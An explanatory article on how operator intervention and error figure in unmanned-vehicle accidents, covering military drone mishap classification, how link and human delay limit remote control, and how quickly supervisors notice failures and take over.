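# Operator intervention and operator error in accidents with unmanned vehicles

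## Who controls an unmanned vehicle, and what counts as an accident

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, car, ground robot or vessel with nobody aboard to steer it. An operator outside the vehicle flies, drives or supervises it, usually with a lot of help from an autopilot. When the vehicle crashes, somebody has to decide whether the operator caused the crash. Most of the evidence on that question comes from military aircraft, because the armed forces keep the longest accident records.

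Studies differ widely on what share of unmanned-aircraft accidents involve human error or human factors. Adams (2005) compares the main figures. A 2003 US Defense Department study found human error in 17 percent of unmanned-aircraft mishaps (the military term for accidents above a set threshold of cost or injury). An Air Force study finished in March 2005 examined 221 accidents in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps and found human factors in 133 (60.2 percent). Other studies put the figure between 34 and 51 percent. The accidents in the 2005 study date from 1994 to 2003, so a sudden decline in operator skill cannot explain the gap.

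This raises two questions: what an operator could have done about the failure in the time available, and what the percentages count. The answer to the first depends on how much control the operator has.

### Direct and supervisory control

"Control" of a vehicle can mean stabilising it, steering it or setting its destination, and an operator may do one of these without the others. Stabilising means holding the vehicle level and pointed the right way against gusts, waves or bumps. On a small drone with four rotors, the onboard computer does this by changing the motor speeds hundreds of times a second, which is too fast for a person. Steering means keeping the vehicle on a path by turning, climbing or slowing down, and often needs a correction only every second or so. Setting the destination may take one decision per trip.

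Direct control means that the operator continuously controls the vehicle's motion by hand. In supervisory control, an autopilot controls the motion while the operator sets goals, monitors the vehicle, and may take over. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two Army aircraft that illustrate the difference.

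The Hunter is a twin-engine aircraft weighing 1,600 pounds. For take-off and landing, an external pilot stands beside the runway and flies it by eye with a hand-held controller much like a hobbyist's. Under this direct control, the pilot has to reverse every sideways command when the aircraft is coming back towards them, because its left is then the pilot's right.

The much smaller Shadow, at 330 pounds, has no external pilot. A launcher throws it into the air. An operator in a ground control station selects an altitude, a heading and an airspeed from a computer menu, and the autopilot flies the aircraft. An automatic system also lands it, usually without any action from the station. During the landing, the crew in the station cannot see the aircraft and receive nothing from its onboard sensors. They must still command the engine to stop, so they rely on an observer outside to tell them that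 the aircraft has touched down.

The two terms describe a phase of a flight better than a machine. After the Hunter climbs out, the external pilot hands control to a second pilot in a ground station, who sets altitude, heading and airspeed with knobs and hands control back for the landing. The pilot and the control mode therefore both change twice in one flight.

A pilot in a ground station may be beside the airfield or on another continent. In August 2025 a US Air Force crew at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota was flying an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, over the Middle East when its fuel system shut down. According to Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper*, a Polish account of the investigation, the most likely cause was a damaged wire, which the crew could not repair remotely. The crew tried twice to restart the engine, without success. The pilot then made a forced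 landing that damaged the landing gear, and US forces later destroyed most of what was left at the site. The accounts differ on how long the aircraft flew without power. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, gives nearly ten minutes, while Portal Obronny gives "over seven". Either was enough time for the crew to attempt two restarts and choose where to land.

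On roads and at sea, the operator often has even less control. The remote supervisor of an automated car typically handles situations that its software cannot resolve. If roadworks block the lane, the car stops and the supervisor approves a way around them, but the car still steers and brakes itself. Some systems do give a remote driver direct control through a wheel and pedals. The supervisor of a vessel sits in a centre on shore, watches the vessel's position and the traffic around it, and changes a waypoint or a speed when necessary. One person may supervise several vehicles. The supervisor of a ship on a collision course may have minutes to act, while the supervisor of a car may have only a second or two, so in practice the car has to do its own emergency braking.

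### Which losses become mishaps

The percentages count only events that qualify for the record as mishaps. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) sets the rule for all the US services, and Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, still listed it as the governing text in May 2026. It defines a mishap as an unplanned event, or series of events, that damages the department's property or injures its people, or that harms others through its activities. In practice, an official classifies an event as a mishap if it caused death, injury, illness or damage and nobody intended that outcome.

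A list of 21 exemptions then excludes some events. The important one for drones covers damage by direct enemy action, including damage from manoeuvres that a crew makes in response to hostile fire or a perceived threat. Accident statistics might well therefore omit an operator who flew into a hillside while dodging a missile. Another exemption covers damage that planners expected in an authorised test. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted at least 35 Reapers lost over a few years: at least 16 over Iran, 7 to Houthi fire in Yemen, and 12 in non-combat accidents that the Air Force had recorded since 2021, which are the only losses of the 35 that belong in accident statistics.

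Mishap records also leave out cases in which operators prevent an accident. If a crew restarts a dead engine and lands without damage, the event is not a mishap. The department calls it a near miss, and each service handles it under its own guidance. A percentage drawn from mishap files therefore covers only cases in which intervention failed, came too late or never happened. It does not show how often operators rescue a failing vehicle, so it is not a rate of operator failure.

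### Cost and the mishap class

Once an event counts as a mishap, officials give it a class from A, the most severe, to D. The class depends on the cost of the damage or the worst injury, whichever gives the more severe class. Because nobody is aboard an unmanned vehicle, the class usually depends on cost. The current US thresholds, published by Naval Safety Command, took effect on 1 October 2019, and U.S. Air Force definitions of February 2024 give the same $2.5 million for Class A. The older columns below are useful only for reading older studies. Their figures come from the 1994 Army rules that Williams reproduced and a memorandum of the Department of Defense (2009), except for the Class D figure in the middle column, which comes from the 2011 instruction.

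| Class | Lowest cost since October 2019 | From October 2009 | Army, 1994 | Injury that also sets the class (current rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
| C | $60,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Injury that costs time off work beyond the day it happened |
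| D | $25,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |

The Navy's table adds a Class E for anything cheaper.

The destruction of a crewed military aircraft is a Class A mishap whatever the aircraft cost. The department's instruction exempts unmanned aircraft from this rule but is inconsistent about which ones. Under its glossary, a destroyed drone is Class A only if the cost or an injury reaches the threshold. Its flow chart exempts only Groups 1 to 3, the drones below 1,320 pounds. The Hunter weighs more than that, and Williams gave its price as $1.2 million. At that price, a wrecked Hunter would be Class A under the flow chart but Class B under the glossary. The Army has gone by cost, under a rule quoted in *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) that classes a destroyed, missing or abandoned drone by the price of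 repairing or replacing it.

The loss of a cheap drone therefore falls into a low mishap class. *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents* (2006) puts the cost of a Shadow at $325,000. A total loss at that price would have been Class B under the Army's 1994 thresholds and would be Class C today. That price is old, however, and some later Shadow accidents cost more than $500,000. The Navy recorded the loss of an MQ-4C Triton in April 2026 as Class A, and The Daily Beast's *Navy Admits $240M Drone Was Lost in Trump War 'Mishap'* (2026) put its price at $240 million. A count of Class A mishaps treats the loss of that Triton the same as the loss of a Reaper worth a tenth as much, and usually leaves out a wrecked Shadow.

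Low prices were partly the result of policy. Reporting on the Defense Department's reliability study before its release, Norris quoted Dyke Weatherington, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, as saying that in the drive for cheaper aircraft "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". If he is right, the drones with the weakest components may also be the ones whose losses rank lowest.

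Many studies of operators select accidents by class, so they can miss relevant accidents in other classes. Feltman and colleagues found 69 Army accidents from fiscal years 2011 to 2015 whose reports listed human error as a contributor. Only 11 were Class A, including just one of the 50 that involved a Shadow. A sample limited to Class A would have missed the other 49 Shadow accidents, which make up most of the 69. Williams faced this limit with the Air Force, whose public website had summaries of 15 Class A mishaps and none from lower classes.

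An accident's class also affects how much is learned about it. The department requires a safety investigation for Classes A to C, but in Class D only for work-related injuries. Williams reported that the Army and Navy had treated drones as vehicles rather than aircraft until shortly before 2004, and that there were really no highly detailed investigations of drone accidents outside the Air Force. Much of his material consisted of one-sentence descriptions.

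Changing the thresholds can also distort trends. When the department doubled the Class A threshold in 2009, it ordered the services to recalculate their 2002 baseline using the new figures. Otherwise, the Class A rate would have appeared to improve even if the number of crashes had not fallen. Other countries set different thresholds. Under *Classification of Aviation Event*, guidance from Australia's military aviation safety authority, DASA, staff who record the destruction of one category of drone switch off the automatic calculation and select Class B by hand.

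### Cause, contributing factor, operator error

The terms for blame vary even more than the classes, and an invented accident helps to distinguish them. A survey company flies a 200-kilogram aircraft under supervisory control. A badly routed oil hose rubs through, and the engine stops 250 metres above a wood. The control station displays the failure in a line of small grey text under the map, and the operator reads it ten seconds later. Meanwhile, the autopilot has been raising the nose to hold altitude, which has slowed the aircraft. The operator should select the glide mode before turning towards a field, but she turns first. Gusts over the trees remove the remaining margin above stall speed, and the aircraft stalls and crashes. Two years earlier, the company had cut engine failures from its simulator course to make the course a day shorter.

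A *cause* is an event or omission without which, in the investigators' view, the accident would not have happened. Here they named the worn hose and the operator's failure to select the glide mode in time. A *contributing factor*, such as the gusts, made the accident more likely or worse but was not enough to bring it about. *Operator error* is an act or omission by the operator that investigators name as a cause, in this case the failure to select the glide mode. A *latent failure* is an earlier weakness in design, training, supervision or organisation that made the accident more likely, such as the shortened course or the grey text. *Human-factors involvement* is the widest term and covers any human contribution counted in a given study, which here could mean the operator, the course, the display and the mechanic who routed the hose.

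These five terms can overlap. "Cause" and "contributing factor" describe how much the accident depended on something, while "latent" describes when and where the weakness arose. Another board might list the shortened course as a cause.

If the investigators decided that nobody could have saved the aircraft after those ten seconds, they would remove the operator's omission from the causes, and the accident would no longer count as operator error. It would still count as involving human factors, because the course and the display have not changed. Across a hundred such accidents, the share with operator error would be 0 or 100 percent depending on that judgement, while the share with human-factors involvement would be 100 percent either way.

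Real studies draw the outer boundary in different places. Williams kept maintenance apart from human factors, on the grounds that mechanics are not flight crew and that their work deserves separate study. A technician who forgets to check the oil before a flight is thus outside his human-factors count. He did let one accident fall into two categories, for instance when a part failed and the display also gave the crew a poor indication of it. Army investigators, as Feltman and colleagues describe their method, look behind each human error for five kinds of inadequacy:

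- support: whether the person had the staff, equipment and supplies for the task
- standards: whether a clear and practical procedure existed
- training: whether the person had received enough of it
- leader: whether superiors enforced the standards
- individual: whether the person knew the standard and chose not to follow it

The 2005 study used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers supervision and organisation as well as the operator's own acts. Its 60 percent figure is for human factors, while the 17 percent figure from 2003 is for human error, so some of the difference may come from the wording alone.

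## Why delay limits how fast a vehicle a person can control

Whether an operator could have prevented a crash depends partly on how long a correction takes to reach the vehicle. Suppose a gust tips a drone to the left while an operator is controlling it directly. An onboard sensor registers the tilt, a computer compresses the camera picture, a radio link sends it down and a screen displays it. The operator sees the tilt, decides on a correction and moves a hand. The drone keeps tipping until the command has traveled back up by radio and a motor or control surface has responded.

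The sum of these lags is the effective delay, written τ (tau). It excludes the vehicle's own dynamics, such as the time a heavy aircraft takes to roll level after its control surfaces move.

### Where the delay comes from

Radio waves cover 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, so on a line-of-sight link nearly all the delay comes from the equipment at the two ends. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports that on a wireless remote-driving system, video took a median of about 62 milliseconds to arrive, including encoding and buffering, and commands took 8 to 10 milliseconds.

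Other networks are slower. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports measured delays of about 100 ms from the operator to the vehicle and 300 ms on the way back. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) point out that communication delay also varies with location, network congestion and even the weather, and that the vehicle may add a significant delay of its own before it acts on a command.

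Controlling a vehicle through a geostationary satellite involves a delay of at least 0.48 seconds, which no equipment can reduce. The satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds. The vehicle's picture and the operator's command each make that trip, and any processing adds to the delay.

The longest lags here come from *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), in which a paralysed participant steered through a brain-computer interface. The researchers measured the lag from each command to the car's first visible movement in the video. It averaged 750 ms on an obstacle course and 1,333 ms at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. The lag at Mcity varied widely, with a standard deviation of 530 ms, which makes it hard to learn how far ahead to steer.

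The operator adds further delay, typically 0.1 to 0.25 seconds for a pilot, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Where a person falls in that range depends on the task. With some controls, the position of the stick sets the vehicle's speed, so centring the stick stops the vehicle. With others, it sets the acceleration, so the vehicle keeps moving after the stick is centred and the operator has to judge its speed as well as its position. Loram, Lakie and Gawthrop measured the delay for both types of control in hand-eye tracking tasks and found 124 ms for speed control and 220 ms for acceleration control.

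All these figures apply to an operator who is already watching the error and correcting it. An operator who must first notice that something has failed needs much longer to respond.

### The crossover model

Engineers can calculate what a given delay costs thanks to a regularity in how people steer. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO's aerospace advisory group, compared pilots who controlled very different simulated vehicles. The pilots changed their own behaviour to suit each vehicle. A sluggish vehicle made them respond to the speed of the error as well as its size, while an easy one did not. As a result, pilot and vehicle together behaved in nearly the same way each time:

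Y_p(jω) · Y_c(jω) = ω_c · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Y_p stands for the pilot and Y_c for the vehicle. The variable ω is the frequency of a disturbance in radians per second, where 2π radians make one full swing back and forth, and j is the imaginary unit, which engineers use to track timing. The factor e^(−jωτ) represents the delay of τ seconds. The pilot largely cancels disturbances slower than the crossover frequency, ω_c, but not faster ones. In effect, the pilot moves the vehicle back at a speed equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier.

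A higher ω_c means a firmer pilot and a smaller error, up to a point. If corrections lag half a swing behind the error, each one pushes the vehicle further in the direction it is already going. The division by jω uses up a quarter of a swing (90 degrees, or π/2 radians), and at the crossover frequency the delay uses up another ω_c·τ. What remains before the half-swing is called the phase margin:

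phase margin = π/2 − ω_c·τ

When ω_c·τ reaches π/2, the phase margin falls to zero and the vehicle oscillates without settling. The vehicle returns to its path without overshooting if ω_c·τ stays below 1/e, about 0.37.

Designers often aim for a margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, which limits ω_c to π/(4τ). That limit is about 2.6 radians per second for a delay of 0.3 seconds and about 0.5 for a delay of 1.5 seconds. Both delays are realistic. The fast wireless link takes about 0.07 seconds, and an operator who has to judge speed adds 0.22, for a total of 0.29. The Mcity lag plus the operator's delay is roughly 1.5 seconds.

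Laboratory measurements suggest that a 45-degree margin is slightly cautious. Typical data in McRuer and Krendel's review show a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds when the hand set the speed, which leaves a margin of about 41 degrees. When the hand set the acceleration, the crossover frequency was 3.25 radians per second and the delay was 0.33 seconds, which leaves about 29 degrees. McRuer and Krendel warn that their subjects were highly motivated, well trained and fully attentive, so these results are close to the best a pilot can achieve.

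Suppose a sudden gust pushes an aircraft two metres off its path. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a 45-degree margin, the aircraft stays two metres off for 0.3 seconds, crosses the path after 0.7 seconds, and overshoots by almost 60 centimetres at one second. The next swing is less than 20 centimetres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the movements are the same size but take five times as long. The aircraft stays two metres off for 1.5 seconds, crosses the path after 3.5 seconds, and reaches its furthest point on the other side after 5 seconds. If a new gust arrives every three seconds, each one hits before the operator has brought the aircraft back from the last.

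A landing flare is harder because it has a deadline. In the last few seconds before touchdown, the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent. Suppose this takes four seconds and the pilot misjudges the first pull. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the pilot has time to correct the mistake and then adjust the correction. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, an aircraft sinking at 3 metres per second drops 4.5 metres before the first correction has any effect. It returns to the intended height half a second before touchdown, and the overshoot would come after the planned touchdown. With a delay that long, it makes more sense to put a pilot beside the runway, as with the Hunter, or to let an automatic system land the aircraft, as with the Shadow.

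### Vehicles that diverge by themselves

In the gust example, the aircraft stayed where the gust had put it until the operator acted. In an unstable vehicle, a small deviation keeps growing until the operator corrects it. McRuer and Krendel's examples of such vehicles include an aircraft with unstable pitch and a car that oversteers above a critical speed. The deviation grows in proportion to its size, at a growth rate λ (lambda), so it doubles every 0.69/λ seconds.

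Assume that the operator uses proportional control, which means pushing back with a strength K times the deviation they saw τ seconds ago. The deviation x then changes at the rate

dx/dt = λ·x(t) − K·x(t − τ)

K has to be greater than λ, or the deviation grows faster than the operator can reduce it. K also has an upper limit, because a strong correction based on old information sends the vehicle too far the other way. At a delay of 0.3 seconds and a growth rate of 2 per second, any K between 2 and about 4 keeps the vehicle under control. At a growth rate of 3 per second, K has to lie between 3 and 3.5. No value of K works once λ·τ reaches 1, so proportional control can work only if a deviation takes longer than about 0.69τ to double.

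No operator can keep the strength of their hand movements within a few percent for long, so the practical limit is stricter than this. The table applies the formulas to four delays. The first three rows assume 0.22 seconds for the operator, and the satellite row assumes the same equipment as the fast wireless link.

| Link | Effective delay (s) | Crossover frequency at a 45° margin (rad/s) | Time until the vehicle first returns to its path after a gust (s) | Shortest doubling time that proportional control can handle (s) |
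|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wireless link | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Slower wireless network | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Remote car at Mcity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.04 |

Operators can raise this limit by anticipating the vehicle's motion. If the operator also responds to how fast the deviation is changing, the theoretical limit rises from λ·τ = 1 to λ·τ = 2, so with the same delay the operator can control a vehicle that diverges twice as fast. An operator who knew the vehicle and every command still in transit exactly, and could predict perfectly, would have no fixed limit. But a disturbance that arrives during the delay would still grow by a factor of e^(λτ) before the operator could respond, so at λ·τ = 3 a deviation of 10 centimetres would become about 2 metres.

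People also need time to anticipate. The review by McRuer and Krendel includes one subject whose delay was 0.14 seconds when his hand set the speed, and 0.43 seconds when it set the acceleration and he had to anticipate. If those figures carry over to an unstable vehicle, anticipating makes control harder on a very fast link, because it triples the operator's delay but only doubles the delay that can be tolerated. On a link that already takes 1.2 seconds, the extra 0.3 seconds matters much less, and anticipating would reduce the shortest manageable doubling time from about 0.93 to 0.57 seconds.

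### Measuring the limit in people

Because control requires λ·τ < 1, a person's delay can be measured by making a task more and more unstable until they lose control. In *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) built a test that raises the growth rate automatically until the person fails. The score is the growth rate at that moment, and the researchers found that it depends primarily on the person's effective delay. A score of 5 per second, for example, would correspond to a delay of about 0.2 seconds.

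Four men later took the test during 90 days in a sealed space-station simulator. According to Allen and Jex, in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, each man pressed on a force-sensing stick to keep a glowing horizontal line near the centre of a screen. The line drifted away faster and faster until it ran off the screen. The crew had trained beforehand in about thirty one-hour sessions, and all four reached stable scores within about 100 trials.

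During the mission, the crew took two versions of the test three times a week. The simpler version required only a push in proportion to the error. In the harder version, the line kept moving after a push, so the crew also had to respond to its speed. They scored lower on the harder version, which Allen and Jex attribute to the extra mental processing time that anticipation requires.

The men also did longer tracking runs at a fixed and easier growth rate, from which Allen and Jex calculated each man's delay separately. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the inverse of the delay, about what one would expect if delay sets most of the limit. The scores were steady, with unexplained variation of only about 7 percent of the average, though they dipped in week 9, when the crew's mood and sleep also worsened. Data from four carefully selected men are little help in estimating how much operators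 in general differ from one another, but Allen and Jex found similar relationships in earlier data from professional pilots.

It is less clear whether an unstable vehicle changes the operator's delay. McRuer and Krendel's example subject had a shorter delay with a mildly unstable system, 0.07 seconds instead of 0.14, but Loram and colleagues found that stability did not affect delay. Loram and colleagues' finding seems more reliable, because McRuer and Krendel estimated their figures by eye for only one subject.

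### Pilot-induced oscillation

An operator can also lose control of a stable vehicle. In a pilot-induced oscillation, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next swing. In the crossover model, this begins when the crossover frequency multiplied by the delay, ω_c·τ, reaches π/2. Each full cycle lasts four times the delay, which is 1.2 seconds for a delay of 0.3 seconds and 6 seconds for a delay of 1.5 seconds. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) gives an example in which the combined lag of pilot and aircraft reaches half a cycle at 6.17 radians per second, so the oscillation would repeat about once a second.

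Operators commonly lose phase margin in two ways. They may start to correct more firmly, as people tend to do near the ground or close to an obstacle, or the delay may increase while they keep steering the same way as before. At a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of 2.6 radians per second, the phase margin is 45 degrees. If network congestion doubles the delay to 0.6 seconds, the margin falls to zero.

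An investigator who reads the control log of such a flight sees that the operator pushed the wrong way on every swing. Without a record of the delay, the investigator may blame the swings on poor flying. Operators usually try to stop the swings by making smaller corrections or briefly letting go of the stick. That works if the vehicle is stable by itself, but if it is unstable, reducing K below λ makes the corrections too weak to stop it from diverging.

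### Move and wait

When delays are long, people often stop steering continuously. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how delay affected the time operators needed to do a simple task with a remote manipulator. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) extended this to more complex tasks. Without being told to, most operators made a short movement without feedback, waited until they could see the result, and then made the next one.

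Move-and-wait keeps the control loop stable because the operator never acts on an outdated picture. But it makes tasks take longer, and Ferrell could accurately predict the added time from trials without any delay. If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and the operator has to stop and check eight times, a delay of 2 seconds adds at least 16 seconds.

The strategy requires a machine that stays put while the operator waits, such as a robot arm, a slow rover or a drone whose autopilot holds it in a hover. It does not work for an aircraft that has lost its engine. Ji and colleagues propose a related idea for remote driving, called act-and-wait, in which an automatic controller works on top of the operator's commands and alternates between acting and waiting to stabilise the vehicle.

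### Experiments with delayed vehicles

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten volunteers with an average age of 23. Each used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route as quickly and accurately as possible, while the software delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. The researchers recorded the robot's average speed and its average sideways distance from the ideal path.

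Speed and accuracy both worsened as the delay grew. When each delay was compared with the next longer one, the first statistically significant loss of both came between 200 and 300 ms. Chen and colleagues interpret the drivers' slowing down as deliberate compensation. The crossover model also gives reason to expect it, because a slower robot strays less during each delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

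The range of 200 to 300 ms is not a sharp threshold, however. With ten participants, only fairly large differences between neighbouring delays can reach statistical significance, so a larger group might have shown a loss at 100 ms. The drivers' brain activity already changed significantly between 100 and 200 ms. Chen and colleagues do not report the order in which drivers experienced the delays, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

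They also suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 ms, which is hard to justify from the same data. The drivers' speed did not fall significantly between 400 and 500 ms, but performance at 400 ms was already well below its level without delay. On a satellite link, the signal's travel time alone is 480 ms.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* reports tests with only the video delayed in three conditions and both the video and the commands delayed in two more. The vehicle strayed further from a simulated route as the video delay increased. With the commands delayed too, its motion became more unstable and more runs ended early. Performance worsened faster than the delay increased. This fits the crossover model, in which the same added delay has little effect when the phase margin is large but can cause a loss of control when the margin is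 small.

The brain-computer interface study found a correlation of −0.95 between lag and driving score, but this figure comes from one participant on three different courses. The course with the shortest lag, 200 ms, was a simulation, while the other two used a real vehicle, so the difficulty of the courses could explain part of the difference in scores.

Some studies use a simple control program instead of a human operator to avoid having to recruit people. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* did this in its simulations, then added tests with human operators because the program could not reproduce human prediction, adaptation or reaction delay. It also increased the delay in signals sent to the vehicle to as much as 500 ms. The small test platform was not designed to move like a full-sized car, so a delay that is safe on the platform may not be safe on a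 road.

### Human pilots against onboard controllers

A computer on board the vehicle needs no radio link and has almost no reaction time. Drone racing is the best-documented contest between such computers and people. Human racers watch live video from the drone's camera and steer by radio. Swift, which raced in 2022 and was described in a 2023 study, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots head to head. It reached about 22 metres per second on an indoor track, won multiple heats and set the fastest time. Its developers had trained part of the software using an external motion-tracking system, which few real sites could provide.

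The organisers of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such aids. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system, which they built at Delft University of Technology. Each drone had one ordinary camera and motion sensors. It had to fly two laps through eleven gates, each 1.5 metres wide inside. The camera took 90 pictures a second, or one every 11 ms. A small neural network sent new commands to the motors 500 times a second and could change them from zero to full power in 2 ms. A human pilot needs at least 100 ms to begin a response.

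The Delft drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. Neither side recorded a time in the final. In other heats, the two champions who recorded times took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds. Two other AI teams recorded no time in their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots who finished in 23 and 24 seconds.

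The Delft result does not show how much of the advantage came from the shorter delay, because the drone also had a map of the gates, motion sensors that took 1,000 or more readings a second, and a controller trained in simulation for speed on that track. Car racing shows that a fast onboard computer is not enough by itself to beat a human driver. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), the best autonomous car at the Abu Dhabi league's first event in 2024 was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, despite carrying seven cameras, four radars and three laser scanners. Lap times improved greatly in the second season.

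A race also provides very little evidence about rare failures. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of their controller and found that the faster ones crashed more often. The most reliable version completed about 88 percent of its 43 flights, and the team attributed most of the failures to development work or hardware. Another version crashed twice in seven flights because hard manoeuvres overloaded its motion sensor. After the engineers changed the software, it completed all three flights, but three flights are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 63 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one flight in a thousand ends in a crash, a team would need about 3,000 consecutive flights without one.

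More flights on the same track would still not cover unexpected events. In a race with four autonomous drones flying at once, the Delft drone hit another team's drone because it had no way to detect it. *On Your Own* (2025), which compares results from human and autonomous racing, lists safety and reliable position estimates at extreme speed as open problems. A faster reaction also doesn't help with every failure. The crew of the Reaper lost in 2025 had at least seven minutes but could not restart the engine.

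## Noticing a failure and taking over in time

A supervisor, unlike an operator who is already steering, may be looking at a map or another vehicle when a fault begins. The supervisor usually needs seconds to notice the fault, work out what it is and take control before correcting anything.

### The time budget

The time budget, T, is the time between the first usable sign of a failure and the last moment at which an action could prevent the loss. A supervisor can save the vehicle only if

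t_detection + t_diagnosis + t_choice + t_command + t_link + t_response < T

The steps can overlap because people often reach for the controls while still deciding what to do, so adding up the step times slightly overestimates the total time. Different factors lengthen each step.

*Detection* takes longer when the operator is looking elsewhere or when the sign is faint. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that near the Nottingham carnival in August 2024, a child commanded a small drone to land while the remote pilot was talking to somebody. The drone came down on another child, who was sitting on someone's shoulders. Some failures have no usable sign. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 210 Unregistered, Sunday 28 July 2019* describes an emergency-services drone that dropped without warning from 70 metres after a motor fault. An object in free fall covers that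 distance in under four seconds.

Diagnosis takes longer when a symptom has several possible causes. In November 2024, a French Navy crew was flying a Camcopter S-100, an unmanned helicopter, at night from a ship in the Gulf of Guinea. According to Aerossurance's *Schiebel Camcopter S-100 Water Impact* (2026), the operators saw a high engine temperature while the aircraft hovered after an approach. They flew a circuit to cool the engine, which would have been sensible if the engine had only been hot, but it was failing and the aircraft hit the sea.

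*Choice* takes longer when the options conflict, for instance when landing immediately means landing among houses. *Command* takes longer when the operator has to work through menus, as with the Predator's autopilot, than when pressing one button is enough.

Link delay matters less in a takeover than in continuous steering, because half a second on a satellite link adds little when the takeover already needs five seconds.

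*Vehicle response* is the time the vehicle needs to carry out the command, which is infinite if the vehicle cannot carry it out at all. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* describes a police drone over Poole that lost one of its two batteries shortly after take-off. This limited its top speed to less than the wind speed at 400 feet, so no command to fly home against the wind could have worked. The drone drifted out of sight, lost contact, began an automatic landing and hit a house.

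A long time budget is therefore worth little without an effective action to take in it, as with the Reaper lost in 2025.

### Why supervisors notice late

People are poor at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had men watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session. A drone supervisor may go months without a serious failure, so Mackworth's task, with several signals every half hour, was probably easier. Unlike his dial, however, modern control stations sound alarms for many faults.

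A supervisor who notices a fault also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Operators build up this knowledge continuously while steering, so those who have been out of the control loop have to rebuild it under pressure. In a 2013 driving experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers had either five or seven seconds to take over from an automated car at 120 km/h. On average, they began to act after 2.10 seconds when given five seconds and after 2.89 seconds when given seven. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that drivers' situation awareness was poor even with seven seconds. They had started to steer or brake before they properly understood what was on the road.

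Drone accident records show a similar pattern, though less directly. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) analysed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, of which 48 involved the crew. They looked for errors and background weaknesses that tended to occur together. Two of the patterns, which accounted for 57 percent of the crew-related cases, were consistent with the crew misperceiving what was happening around the aircraft. The patterns are tentative because there were only 48 cases, and they depend on how coders classified each one.

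Trust in the automation also affects how closely people watch it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two flying tasks by hand in a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers with the constant system had learned to leave the gauges alone, which let them concentrate on the other tasks and usually did no harm. Watching a reliable system less closely can be reasonable, because an operator who constantly checks a system that fails once a year wastes nearly all of that effort and, with several vehicles to supervise, may neglect something more likely to go wrong.

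### Measured takeover times

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. A participant sits in an automated car, often reading or using a phone, until an alert or an obstacle requires them to drive. Takeover time is measured from that moment until they steer, brake or press a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

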